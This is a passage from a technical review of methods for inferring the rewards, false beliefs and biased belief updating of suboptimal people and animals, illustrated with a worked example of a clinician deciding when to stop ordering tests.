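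The researchers then used the estimate to help the players. When a player pressed a key, the computer worked out what the player expected to happen in the slower game and carried out the action that came closest to that result in the real one. Each person played 45 rounds with this assistance and 45 without it, in an order that varied between people. With assistance, they landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The craft's average speed was 30% lower, and players took 84 actions a minute instead of 18, which let them steady the craft with quick bursts from different thrusters. When players rated whether the game carried out their intended actions on a seven-point scale, the average was 2.75 without assistance and 5.25 with it.

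These results show that the players' errors had a common direction, which noisy optimality does not predict. The researchers based each player's assistance on the play of earlier participants, and later fitting the model to that player's own unassisted rounds gave the same result. It is less clear that a false belief caused the errors, because a player who understood the physics but reacted slowly would also behave as if the game were slower than it was. The experiment had no condition that simply slowed the craft down for everyone, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from modelling beliefs.

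Reddy and colleagues assume that the player's beliefs stay fixed, which they consider reasonable for people who have practised but still find a system unintuitive. Their models of subjective dynamics had at most seven parameters in continuous tasks, and they acknowledge that larger models would need stronger remedies for multiple solutions.

### Inverse rational control

Researchers can rarely treat an animal's reward as known, because animals cannot say what they want. Animals also act on partial information. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) introduced a method that estimates rewards and subjective dynamics together in a partially observable problem. Pitkow explained the idea to Cashin-Garbutt as a search through a family of artificial agents, each using the best policy for a different world. The researchers give each agent the animal's task and find the one that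 behaves most like the animal. They then attribute that agent's assumptions and preferences to the animal.

A single list of parameters, θ, describes the believed dynamics, the believed observation model and the subjective rewards and costs. In the 2018 version, the researcher knows what the animal saw and did, but not what it believed at each moment. The computer starts with a guess for θ and calculates how probable each possible sequence of beliefs is, given the animal's observations and actions. It then adjusts θ to make the actions and the changes of belief more probable across those sequences, and repeats both steps. This procedure, called expectation-maximisation, never makes the fit worse, but it can settle on a θ that fits better than nearby values without being the best overall. Wu and colleagues have the agent choose actions using a softmax with a low temperature, so that the fit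 changes smoothly with θ.

The method was tested on a simulated forager with two food boxes. Food appeared and disappeared in each box at random, and a coloured light gave an unreliable hint about whether it was there. Opening a box subtracted 0.3 of a food reward, each of the two steps between the boxes subtracted 0.2, and resting in the middle added 0.2. Food appeared with a probability of 0.15 per step in one box and 0.10 in the other, but the forager believed the probabilities were 0.20 and 0.15. It was also wrong about how quickly food vanished and how reliable the lights were. From 5,000 steps of behaviour, the method recovered parameters close to the forager's own, and its estimates of the forager's changing beliefs correlated strongly with the actual beliefs.

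A new forager built from the estimated parameters behaved much like the original, choosing each action about as often and waiting about as long between openings. But Wu and colleagues also observed that two parameters can offset each other, which weakens this evidence that the estimates are accurate. A forager that expects more food opens the boxes more often, while one that assigns a larger penalty to opening them does so less often, so errors in the two estimates can cancel out in behaviour.

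Kwon and colleagues extended the method to continuous movement and to sensory noise that the researcher cannot observe. They tested it on a virtual-reality task in which a target, the "firefly", blinks briefly and the animal has to steer to where it was. Without landmarks, the animal must work out its position from the apparent motion of the ground. Solving the task anew for every candidate θ would take too long, so Kwon and colleagues trained one neural network to act well for every θ in the range, with θ as an input. They then searched for the value that best explained the observed paths. With 500 simulated paths of 5 to 15 steps each, their estimates closely matched the true parameters. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the work, complained that the description of this test was too thin to replicate, though the supplement linked to the code.

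In *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020) went on to look for the estimated beliefs in the brain activity of a forager, with both brain and forager simulated. In all of these recovery tests, the agent planned perfectly, apart from a little noise, for some model in the family the researchers searched. The tests show that the method finds the right model when the family contains one, but they cannot show whether any model in the family describes a living animal.

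The evidence from real subjects is still limited. The conference abstract *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) reported that the fitted model captured monkeys' behaviour in the firefly task. By this account, the monkeys valued targets straight ahead more than those to the side, and they changed how much they relied on what they saw when the joystick behaved unexpectedly.

In *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, Chen, Noel and colleagues later fitted the model to 14 people with autism and 25 without. No single parameter clearly separated the groups, but a combination separated them better. The believed effect of the joystick on turning contributed most, which may explain why the participants with autism took more sharply curved paths. However, with at least eight parameters and only 39 people, some combination would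 separate the groups to a degree by chance, and the paper reports no check on new participants.

A more general problem is that a large enough family of models could make almost any behaviour look rational. Pitkow partly accepts this. He told Cashin-Garbutt that by rational he means "optimal but for the wrong model", and that behaviour that seems irrational may simply have a reason nobody has found yet. Researchers can test whether a particular animal is rational in this sense only if they fix the family of models in advance and check its predictions in new conditions.

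### Later methods

Later work relaxes several of these assumptions. In *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, Straub and Rothkopf analyse people who follow a moving target with a computer mouse. They estimate how a person's model of the target's motion differs from the real motion, along with the person's perceptual uncertainty, random variability in movement and reluctance to exert effort. This helps distinguish errors caused by a false belief about the motion from those caused by imprecise perception or movement, which was not attempted in the Lunar Lander study.

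*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on suboptimal people, including that of Reddy and colleagues, treats their policy as fixed. It instead studies how to infer rewards from someone who is still learning.

Other methods infer rewards without describing beliefs. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards from behaviour whatever the cause of errors in the behaviour. The model came close to the best possible score on an earlier benchmark of suboptimal behaviour, but the approach depends on new behaviour coming from the same distribution as the training examples.

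In *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, Nicoletti and Celani (2026) reconstruct an animal's decision process as movement between a few internal states, without needing to know its environment. They have applied this method to rats that accumulate evidence and mice that decide under uncertainty. The internal states summarise what the animal has seen, but they can be read as beliefs about something in particular only once a researcher interprets them.

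Theoretical work has also clarified what an analyst can recover from an agent's behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to extract dynamics from the policy of a sufficiently capable agent, and proves that they match the real dynamics to within an error bound. These dynamics reflect what the agent has learned about the real environment, but identifying the subjective model it uses to choose its actions would take further assumptions about its consistency. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) starts from the premise that behaviour may fit many world models, and examines which actions an agent might take in new conditions under any of them. For the clinician who stops at two, this would mean reporting every rule she might follow if the cost of a test changed, for any believed accuracy from 75% to 96%.

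### Why experience does not correct the error

People receive feedback all the time, so it may seem strange that their false beliefs persist. An ordinary overestimate often does not. Suppose that the clinician considers 70% and 80% equally likely and later learns each patient's true condition. Each correct test result multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 7/8, and each wrong one multiplies them by 3/2. Since 70% of results are correct, the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of

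0.7 × log(7/8) + 0.3 × log(3/2) = 0.028

per test. After 200 tests, the odds in favour of the truth are typically about 280 to 1.

This correction can fail if the agent never takes the action that would reveal its mistake. A clinician who thinks that the tests are worthless will not order any, and so will not find out that she is wrong. It also fails if the agent does not consider the truth possible. Robert Berk analysed this case in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). Suppose that an agent considers a set of models, each of which gives a probability p_θ(x) to every observation x, while the real probability is p(x). The distance of a model from the truth is

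K(θ) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / p_θ(x) )

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect model and positive for any other. By the law of large numbers, the log odds of a closer model against a more distant one grow with each observation, on average, by the difference between their distances, as in the calculation above. Berk showed that, under suitable conditions, Bayes' rule makes the agent increasingly certain of the closest model in its set, or of the closest ones if there is a tie, even if the closest model is a poor one.

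In Berk's setting, the agent's actions don't affect what it observes. In a decision problem they do, so its beliefs and its data influence each other. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo describe where this process can settle in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (2016), and extend the idea to Markov decision processes in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2021). In such an equilibrium, the agent's policy is the best one for its beliefs, and its beliefs favour the models that come closest to the truth in the situations its policy produces, so more experience only strengthens the error. Esponda and Pouzo give conditions under which behaviour must reach such an equilibrium if it settles, though it may never settle. Their agents apply Bayes' rule correctly, whereas an agent with a faulty update rule can stay wrong even if its set of models includes the truth.

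Suppose that a test is still right 70% of the time, but that half of all patients have something in their blood that makes every repeat test give the same result as the first, right or wrong. The clinician has never thought of this possibility. She considers every accuracy from 50% to 100%, but all of her models assume that each test errs independently of the others.

If she later learns the patients' true conditions, her estimate of the accuracy converges to 70%, which is the share of correct results in both groups and the right figure for a single test. She therefore declares at a lead of 3, which would be ideal if errors were independent. After three positive results in a row, she puts the probability of illness at 0.927 and values a declaration at 6.64. The real probability is 0.761, and the declaration is worth −0.98. She expects to get 92.7% of diagnoses right and lose 0.41 per patient,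 but gets 81% right and loses 3.26. A clinician who knew the errors were not independent would declare if the first two tests agreed and otherwise continue to a lead of 3. That policy loses 2.99, so the false assumption adds 0.27 to her loss per patient for as long as she holds it.

She could notice how many of her diagnoses are wrong if she compared her success rate with what she had expected and began to doubt the assumption of independence. But updating by Bayes' rule would not lead her to do this, because it only moves probability between models she already considers. None of those models fits her records better than an accuracy of 70%.

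Her policy did not affect her estimate in this case, but it does if she never learns who was really ill and has to judge the tests by how often they agree. Patients whose results never change make the tests look better than they are. If she starts by declaring at a lead of 3, her estimate tends towards 81%. If the tests were that accurate, a lead of 2 would be enough, so she begins to stop earlier. The shorter records raise her estimate to 84%, which still calls for a lead of 2, so her policy stops changing. She expects to get 97% of diagnoses right but gets only 77% right. She loses 3.05 per patient, less than when she knew the outcomes, because overrating the tests happens to stop her from ordering some of the useless ones.

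## Biased belief updating

An agent that knows exactly how the world works can still draw the wrong conclusion from what it sees. The usual way to describe such errors comes from the economist David Grether, who used it in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model* (1980). It starts from Bayes' rule in the form of odds. The odds of illness are the probability of illness divided by the probability of health. The likelihood ratio of a test result is how many times more probable the result is in an ill patient than in a healthy one, which is 7/3 for a positive result from a test that is right 70% of the time. Grether's form gives each part a weight:

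log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

Here a and b are weights, not an action and a belief. Bayes' rule sets both to 1. If a is below 1, the agent underweights its prior belief, a bias psychologists call base-rate neglect. The agent under-reacts to evidence if b is below 1 and over-reacts if b is above 1.

Suppose that only 10% of patients are ill and the clinician orders one test.

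| Update | a | b | Belief in illness after a positive test | After a negative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 20.6% | 4.5% |
| Base-rate neglect | 0.5 | 1 | 43.8% | 12.5% |
| Under-reaction | 1 | 0.5 | 14.5% | 6.8% |
| Over-reaction | 1 | 1.64 | 30.8% | 2.7% |

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, distinguish overinference, taking a signal to be more informative than it is, from overreaction, any excessive change of belief. Only a b above 1 produces overinference, but base-rate neglect can also produce overreaction. The clinician with base-rate neglect judges the test itself correctly, yet her estimate after a positive result is more than twice the correct figure.

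When half of all patients are ill, the log prior odds are zero, so a does not affect the first update. It matters from the second result onwards because each posterior becomes the next prior. If a is 0.5, each new result halves the weight of all the earlier ones, so their order matters. A positive result followed by a negative one leaves the clinician 40% confident of illness, while the reverse order leaves her 60% confident. Consecutive positive results raise her confidence to 70%, 78% and then 81%, but it can never exceed 84.5%, the level an ideal clinician reaches after two.

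### Updates that favour one conclusion

Grether's weights are the same whatever the evidence points to. In confirmation bias, the update depends on what the agent already thinks. Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag modelled this in *First Impressions Matter* (1999) as a tendency to misread. Their agent reads evidence correctly if it supports the agent's current opinion, or if the agent has no opinion yet. If the evidence contradicts that opinion, then

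Pr(agent reads the evidence as support) = q

The agent doesn't know that it misreads some evidence, so it applies Bayes' rule to what it read. Supporting evidence therefore has its full effect, while contrary evidence has on average 1 − 2q times the effect it should have. When q is 0.5, the misreadings cancel out the correct readings, and contrary evidence has no effect on average.

Suppose the clinician has a q of 0.5 and otherwise follows the ideal rule, making a diagnosis once one kind of result leads by three. She expects to be right 92.7% of the time but is actually right 78% of the time, because she tends to misread later results as agreeing with a misleading first one. Even with unlimited testing, she would become ever more certain of the wrong diagnosis in 19% of cases. For example, if a patient is ill and she leans towards health, she reads 65% of the results as further signs of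 health. In this example, she can become permanently convinced of the wrong diagnosis whenever q exceeds 0.29. Below that, she eventually settles on the right one if she keeps testing.

In motivated updating, the weight depends on what the agent would like to be true:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + b₊ × log likelihood ratio, for good news

log posterior odds = log prior odds + b₋ × log likelihood ratio, for bad news

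with b₊ greater than b₋. A clinician who hopes that her patient is healthy might have a b₊ of 1 and a b₋ of 0.5. One positive and one negative result would then leave her only 40% confident of illness instead of 50%. In this model, what the agent wants affects what it believes, whereas a Bayesian agent's rewards affect its beliefs only through the evidence it chooses to gather.

The evidence for motivated updating is mixed. In *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022), Markus Möbius, Muriel Niederle and colleagues gave students noisy feedback about their performance on an IQ quiz. The students changed their beliefs too little after both good and bad news, but responded more to good news. In *Good News and Bad News Are Still News* (2019), Alexander Coutts compared feedback that people cared about with neutral information and found similar asymmetries in both. An asymmetry is therefore weak evidence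 of wishful thinking unless the experiment includes a neutral comparison.

### Weak and strong signals

Most of the experimental evidence comes from a design called "bookbag and poker chips". The experimenter describes two bags with different mixtures of coloured chips, secretly picks one, draws chips from it and asks the participant how likely each bag is to be the one picked. Because the participant knows the mixtures, the experimenter can calculate the correct answer and estimate a and b by regression.

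Daniel Benjamin's *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (2019) reviews this literature. According to Augenblick and colleagues, it covers 500 groups of experimental observations from 21 papers in which people judged between two states using symmetric signals, which are equally accurate in both states. Benjamin concluded that under-reaction is by far the more common error and that it gets worse as the signals become more informative. Under-reaction is hard to reconcile with financial markets, where prices seem to move too much. But in experiments with a single symmetric signal, the signal had always been right at least 60% of the time, and much of the daily news in a market is far less informative than that.

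Augenblick and colleagues suspected that people over-react to weak signals. In their model, a person knows which way to change a belief but has only a rough estimate of how far. Knowing that the estimate is rough, the person moves it towards a signal strength that seems typical, which makes weak signals look too strong and strong signals too weak. If S is the absolute value of the log likelihood ratio, and both S and the errors in estimating it follow log-normal distributions, the average perceived strength is

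k × S^β, where β = σ_S² ÷ (σ_S² + σ_e²)

Here σ_S² measures how much true strengths vary, and σ_e² measures how much the person's estimates err, both on a log scale. The constant k depends on the strength the person expects. β is 1 if the estimates are perfect and near 0 if they are useless, in which case the person responds the same way to every signal. In Grether's terms, b equals k × S^(β − 1), so it falls as the signal gets stronger.

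To test this, they recruited 500 people online in March 2021. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw a card from either a green or a purple deck and gave the probability that it came from each. The decks contained 337 or 1,665 cards, awkward numbers that made the exact answer hard to calculate. The card's suit identified the right deck with an accuracy between about 50.5% and 95.3%. Five randomly chosen people received a bonus of $10 or $100, and better answers raised their chance of getting $100.

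Almost everyone moved in the right direction. They treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. The estimates were 0.88 for k and 0.76 for β, which give the following averages:

| Accuracy of the signal | b | Belief after one signal, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.29 | 56% |
| 64% | 1.00 | 64% |
| 70% | 0.92 | 68% |
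| 80% | 0.81 | 76% |
| 95% | 0.68 | 88% |

On these figures, people should judge the clinic's tests nearly correctly. A b of 1.64 would be typical only for a signal that is about 52% accurate.

When the two decks were identical and the card meant nothing, 96% of answers were exactly 50%. A dislike of leaving a belief unchanged is therefore unlikely to explain the over-reaction to weak signals. The pattern was also stronger in people whose responses varied more, in earlier rounds, and in people with lower scores on a short reasoning test, as we would expect if it comes from rough estimates.

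A second experiment in 2024, with another 500 people, varied the prior by using two, three or four decks, only one of them green. The prior probability of the green deck was therefore a half, a third or a quarter. The pattern reappeared, and the overall estimate of a was 0.98, which is very little base-rate neglect. The neglect was significant for strong signals and absent for weak ones.

People may also respond differently to a series of results than to a single one. Augenblick and colleagues replicated an older finding by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky that several signals together have less effect than one signal of the same total strength. The clinician sees her test results one at a time, so an estimate of b based on single results could be too high for her.

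### From card decks to markets

Card problems resemble an arithmetic exam, so Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning at different points in a hypothetical game. A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence about the final result, while one late in the fourth may decide it. The fans over-reacted early in the game and under-reacted at the end, switching in the third quarter.

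Nobody knows the correct belief at each moment in a real market, but we can test beliefs without it. A Bayesian's beliefs move only in response to new information. Movement is the sum of squared changes in belief, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the person assigns to the event. For a Bayesian, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

In the clinic example, the uncertainty before any test is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Suppose the clinician orders one test and then learns the patient's true condition. If she moves from 50% to 70% after a positive result, the expected movement is 0.04 from the test and 0.21 from learning the truth, which adds up to 0.25. If she over-reacts and moves to 80%, the two parts are 0.09 and 0.22, and their total of 0.31 is more than the initial uncertainty. If she moves only to 60%, the total is 0.23, which is less than the initial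 uncertainty. An observer could detect both errors over many patients without knowing the test's accuracy.

Augenblick and colleagues applied this test to more than 5 million transactions on about 260,000 sporting events and to about 20 years of options on the S&P 500 index. They used the time left before the outcome as a stand-in for signal strength, because today's news is a better guide to share prices tomorrow than in three months. The beliefs implied by the prices moved too much when the outcome was far away. In the last two weeks before an option expired, their movement was equal to or smaller than the fall in uncertainty.

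The market evidence is less direct than the experiments because prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk and time is only a rough measure of strength. Still, it is consistent with the experimental results, and the stakes in markets are much higher.

b also depends on factors other than signal strength. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information under-reacted when asked to infer a hidden state and over-reacted when asked to forecast an outcome. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, predict over-reaction in complex environments, because people first simplify the problem by focusing on its most noticeable features. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* also attributes misjudged strength to limited attention, and argues that neglecting several features at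 once can break the pattern of weak and strong signals.

These results make it risky to treat b as a fixed trait. If a hospital estimated a clinician's b using its current tests, it could not assume that the same value would describe how she responds to a better test or answers a different question about the same patient.

### Evidence that fades from memory

Someone may also reach the wrong belief because she has forgotten part of the evidence. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *More than Irrational*, model an agent that reasons correctly from a corrupted record of what it has seen. Its belief is

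b̃(s_t) ∝ Σ p(s_0) × Π O(õ_i | s_i) T(s_i | s_{i−1}, ã_{i−1})

where õ and ã are the observations and actions as the agent now remembers them, and the sum runs over every possible sequence of earlier states. This is Bayes' rule applied to the whole remembered history. The agent cannot simply update its latest belief, because a change in its memory of an old observation changes everything it inferred from that observation.

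In the experiments, the memory decay rule's parameter θ is the probability that the agent forgets a relevant observation at each step, including one it has just made. A value of 0 means perfect memory and a value of 1 means none.

If a clinician forgets test results in this way, and a forgotten result leaves a blank, she still remembers a result after n steps with probability (1 − θ)^n. If she starts from even odds, her log odds then follow Grether's form on average, with both a and b equal to 1 − θ. But her belief jumps whenever she forgets a result, whereas with base-rate neglect it would fade smoothly. After two positive results, for example, her belief may fall from 84.5% back to 70% without any new evidence.

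Zhu and colleagues tested the model on a T-maze, a standard working-memory task. A simulated agent starts in a corridor with a room at one end and two exits at the other. An object in the room shows which exit leads to the reward, and the reward shrinks with time. The agent sees only the squares around it, so it has to visit the room, remember the object and go to the matching exit.

The researchers trained a separate policy for each level of forgetting, θ, so each agent learned to act with the memory it had. With a θ of 0, the agent stepped into the room, saw the object and went straight to the correct exit. At 0.4, it stayed to look at the object several times, and at 0.7 it sometimes forgot on the way and turned back to check. An agent with no memory skipped the room and guessed which exit to take.

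An observer who does not know θ sees what the agent saw and did, but not what it remembers. To estimate both θ and the agent's memory, Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter. A particle is a guess with a weight attached. The outer particles are guesses at θ, and each of them carries a set of inner particles, which are guesses at the current contents of memory. At every step, the computer:

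1. adds the new observation to each guessed memory and lets the memory decay at the rate that goes with it;
2. calculates the belief that an agent with that memory would hold;
3. finds the probability that such an agent would take the action that the observer saw;
4. multiplies the weight of the guessed memory by this probability, and adds up the weights for each guess at θ.

A guess gains weight when it makes the agent's behaviour likely. For example, when a simulated agent doubles back to the room, perfect memory becomes a poor explanation for its behaviour.

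In runs of 100 steps with true values of θ from 0 to 1, the average error of the estimate fell by 90% within 45 steps and ended at 0.009. The filter could take a while to distinguish similar values. When the true value was 0.4, for example, 0.6 also remained plausible for some time.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a simulated assistant that could remind the agent of what it had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell it what to do. The assistant mostly left agents with good memories alone and reminded moderately forgetful ones shortly before they had to choose an exit. It relied more on instructions for the most forgetful agents, because they would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

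All these results come from simulations in which the agents forgot exactly as the model assumes, so they are not evidence that people forget in this way. The filter was also given the maze, the reward and the form of the memory decay, and the true θ was always among its candidate values. Zhu and colleagues expect their simple memory model to be inadequate for realistic agents.

Forgetting can also affect the belief directly. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) simulates agents that compare the heights of bars in a chart while memory decay blurs their beliefs. A little decay made them more accurate, because they became less certain and looked for longer. This helped most with a fast strategy that otherwise committed too early. The accuracy of a slower strategy fell sharply when the decay rate rose above 0.2.

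### Same beliefs, different forecasts

A clinician who believes her tests are 80% accurate multiplies the odds of illness by 4 after each positive result. So does a clinician who knows they are 70% accurate but has a b of about 1.64, because (7/3)^1.64 is roughly 4. Both divide the odds by 4 after a negative result. If they start from the same belief, they will agree after every sequence of results, so we could not distinguish them using records of their beliefs about patients.

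The clinicians disagree about what the next test will show. A clinician who assigns probability p to illness and thinks the tests have accuracy r expects a positive result with probability pr + (1 − p)(1 − r).

| Lead of positive tests | Belief of both clinicians | Chance of another positive: believes 80% | Chance of another positive: knows 70% | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
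| 1 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.580 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.676 | 0.638 |

The over-reacting clinician's forecasts are also too high once testing has begun, but only because she is too sure that the patient is ill.

If the second clinician does not realise that she over-reacts, both declare at a lead of 2 and get the same results. Before the first test, however, the clinician who overrates the tests expects to gain 3.55, while her colleague expects to lose 0.41, as an ideal clinician would. An observer could therefore tell them apart by their forecasts but not by their stopping rule.

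In *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, Bohren and Hauser (2024) distinguish retrospective bias, an error in interpreting evidence that has arrived, from prospective bias, an error in anticipating future beliefs. A false belief about a test's accuracy normally produces both, but each can occur without the other. Bohren and Hauser cite an experiment by Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann in which people learned correctly from their past behaviour but underestimated how much they would learn in future.

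### When a wrong model can replace a biased update

Researchers often want to represent a biased update as a wrong model, because a model also specifies what the agent expects to see, and the agent needs those expectations to plan. Results on lasting misspecification, such as those on Berk–Nash equilibrium, would then also apply. But an update rule alone usually does not determine the model.

Suppose a test can be positive, negative or inconclusive. A clinician who thinks a diagnosis is 50% likely moves to 80% after a positive result, to 20% after a negative one, and stays at 50% after an inconclusive one. She may expect inconclusive results 20% or 80% of the time, with the rest split evenly between positive and negative. Both expectations are consistent with her updates, but she would pay much more for the test if she expected inconclusive results only 20% of the time.

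Bohren and Hauser therefore combine the update rule with a belief forecast, which is the agent's probability distribution over the beliefs it will hold after the next signal. They prove that a single misspecified model can represent the pair if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The forecast is plausible, meaning that the average of the beliefs the agent expects to hold equals its present belief.
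- There are no unexpected beliefs. The agent must anticipate the beliefs that its update rule can produce, and its rule must be able to produce the beliefs it anticipates.

When the pair meets these conditions, exactly one model fits. If there are only a few possible results and each leads to a different belief, we can find that model by running Bayes' rule backwards. The probability of a result in an ill patient is the forecast probability of that result, times the belief in illness it would produce, divided by the current belief in illness.

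The over-reacting clinician shows how the conditions can fail. At a lead of 1, her belief is 0.8 and she expects a positive result with probability 0.62. If she knows that she over-reacts, she expects her belief to rise to 0.941 or fall back to 0.5. Her expected belief is 0.62 × 0.941 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 0.774. She expects to become less confident on average, which a Bayesian never does, so her forecast is not plausible.

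If she is unaware of her bias, she expects Bayes' rule to move her belief to 0.903 or 0.632. Those beliefs average 0.8, but her update rule never produces them. The only forecast that satisfies both conditions gives a positive result a probability of 0.68, which corresponds to a test with 80% accuracy. The clinician who overrates the tests makes this forecast, but her over-reacting colleague does not.

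These failures are stark because a test with two results allows few different forecasts. Bohren and Hauser show that with many possible signals, the condition on unexpected beliefs is mild, and the same update rule can be consistent with many forecasts. In a model of a firm searching for a good option, they find that prospective and retrospective bias may offset or amplify each other, so correcting only one could make the firm's decisions worse.

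They also use their result to study a general version of Rabin and Schrag's model of confirmation bias. A person who learns alone can settle on a false conclusion, as in the original. When people learn from one another, the outcome also depends on how they forecast beliefs.

### Base-rate neglect as belief in change

Some update rules cannot be represented by any misspecified model, even if we ignore forecasts. With two states, a misspecified model can represent a rule only if at least one result raises the agent's belief and another lowers it, or if no result changes it. The clinician with base-rate neglect violates this condition when only 10% of patients are ill, since her belief that a patient is ill rises to 43.8% after a positive test and to 12.5% after a negative one. No false belief about the test's accuracy could produce both increases from a prior of 10%.

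A false belief about the dynamics could. Suppose she thinks that a patient's condition changes between one observation and the next with probability ε, from ill to healthy or the other way. Before she reads the next result, she should adjust her belief p to

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

This moves the prior towards 50%, as base-rate neglect does. If ε is 0.1875, a prior of 10% becomes 25%, and Bayes' rule then gives exactly the same posteriors, 43.8% and 12.5%, as for the clinician with an a of 0.5.

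A given ε matches a given a exactly only at particular beliefs. Near 50%, log odds are roughly proportional to the distance from 50%, so adjusting for expected change multiplies them by about 1 − 2ε. An ε of 0.1 has the same effect as an a of 0.78 when the belief is 70%, but an a of 0.46 when it is 99%. Someone who expects the state to change will give up near-certainty faster than someone with a constant a. A clinician who believes in change also expects some healthy patients to fall ill before the next test, while one who only neglects base rates need not expect this.

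Discounting old evidence is the right response if the state changes. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) show in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* that when the agent's model is wrong, some updates that violate Bayes' rule outperform Bayesian ones. For example, the clinician who wrongly assumed that repeat tests err independently was far too sure of illness after three positive results. A b of 0.46 would have given her the correct probability of 76.1%.

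## Bounded rational control, a model that combines the three

A clinician who stops testing too early may be choosing carelessly, misjudging her tests or misreading their results. The models so far have mostly dealt with one of these faults at a time, but a clinician could have all three. Jarrett and colleagues designed bounded rational control to give each fault its own parameter, so that an analyst can estimate all three parameters together from one set of records.

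Noisy optimality describes only a decision policy and assumes correct beliefs. Bounded rational control adds a recognition policy, ρ(b′ | b, a, o), which gives the probability that an agent moves from belief b to belief b′ after it takes action a and observes o. An ideal agent applies Bayes' rule to the true observation model and dynamics, so only one b′ is possible. A bounded agent has several candidate models, each with a complete set of dynamics and an observation model. When the agent considers action a at belief b, it gives model m the weight σ(m | b, a). It then draws a model at random using these weights and applies Bayes' rule as if that model were true, so the same test result can lead the same clinician to different beliefs on different days.

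### Three information costs

The agent has a default for each part of its thinking. It has a default action rule, π0(a), which it follows if it does not deliberate. It has neutral knowledge of the dynamics, σ0(m), which is the weight it gives each model before it considers what it would like to be true. It also has a default belief about the state. Moving away from any of these has an information cost, and the agent maximises

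expected total reward − α × action cost − β × model cost − η × belief cost

The first two costs are Kullback–Leibler divergences:

action cost = Σ π(a | b) log( π(a | b) / π0(a) )

model cost = Σ σ(m | b, a) log( σ(m | b, a) / σ0(m) )

The belief cost measures, in the same way, how far the agent's new beliefs are from its default belief. The agent incurs the costs at every step and discounts them as it discounts rewards. The parameters α, β and η each set how much reward one unit of information is worth.

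Ortega and Braun used the same action cost to derive softmax choice. The model cost is less intuitive, because it treats beliefs about the world as something an agent can choose. If β is positive, the agent leans towards models in which its plans turn out well, and the cost limits how far it departs from what it knows. If β is negative, it leans towards models in which they turn out badly, choosing the weights that minimise its expected value, again with a penalty for departing from what it knows.

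### Solving the model

We can solve the problem from the inside out. Start with the value of an action if model m is true:

K_m(b, a) = R(b, a) + γ × (average of V(b′) under m) − η × (belief cost under m)

Here R(b, a) is the expected reward at belief b. The agent chooses its weights on the models to maximise Σ σ(m | b, a) K_m(b, a) minus β times the model cost. The method that produced softmax choice from the action cost also works here, and gives

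σ(m | b, a) = σ0(m) exp(K_m(b, a) / β) ÷ Σ σ0(m′) exp(K_m′(b, a) / β)

In words, the agent multiplies the neutral weight of each model by the exponential of its value over β. Putting these weights back into the objective gives the value of the action:

Q(b, a) = β log Σ σ0(m) exp(K_m(b, a) / β)

The same calculation, with actions in place of models, then gives the decision policy:

π(a | b) = π0(a) exp(Q(b, a) / α) ÷ Σ π0(a′) exp(Q(b, a′) / α)

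V(b) = α log Σ π0(a) exp(Q(b, a) / α)

V also appears in the first equation, so the computer repeats the cycle until the values settle. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, had already derived both solutions for an agent that sees the state directly and has no belief cost. They proved that in their version the cycle converges to a single answer, whether the agent is optimistic or pessimistic. (Their α and β are the inverses of the ones used here.)

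The clinician's hospital, for example, bought one of two equally common makes of test, one right 60% of the time and the other 80%. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose she has time for at most one test before she must declare a diagnosis, and η is zero. Declaring at once is worth −13. With the better make, one result would take her belief to 80%, where a declaration is worth 0.8, so testing is worth −1 + 0.95 × 0.8 = −0.24. With the poorer make, testing is worth −8.98.

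If β is 10, the clinician multiplies the neutral weights by exp(−0.024) and exp(−0.898). The better make then has a weight of 0.71 instead of 0.50. She values the test at −3.68, while a neutral colleague values it at the average, −4.61. If α is also 10 and her default is to pick each of the three actions with equal probability, she orders the test 56% of the time.

### Optimism and over-reaction

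The same tilt changes what the clinician learns from the result. She starts from even odds, so after a positive test her average belief that the patient is ill equals the accuracy she attributes to the test.

| β | Attitude | Weight on the better make | Average belief after a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Very pessimistic | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| −10 | Pessimistic | 29.4% | 65.9% |
| Very large, either sign | Neutral | 50.0% | 70.0% |
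| 100 | Barely optimistic | 52.2% | 70.4% |
| 10 | Optimistic | 70.6% | 74.1% |
| 1 | Very optimistic | 100.0% | 80.0% |

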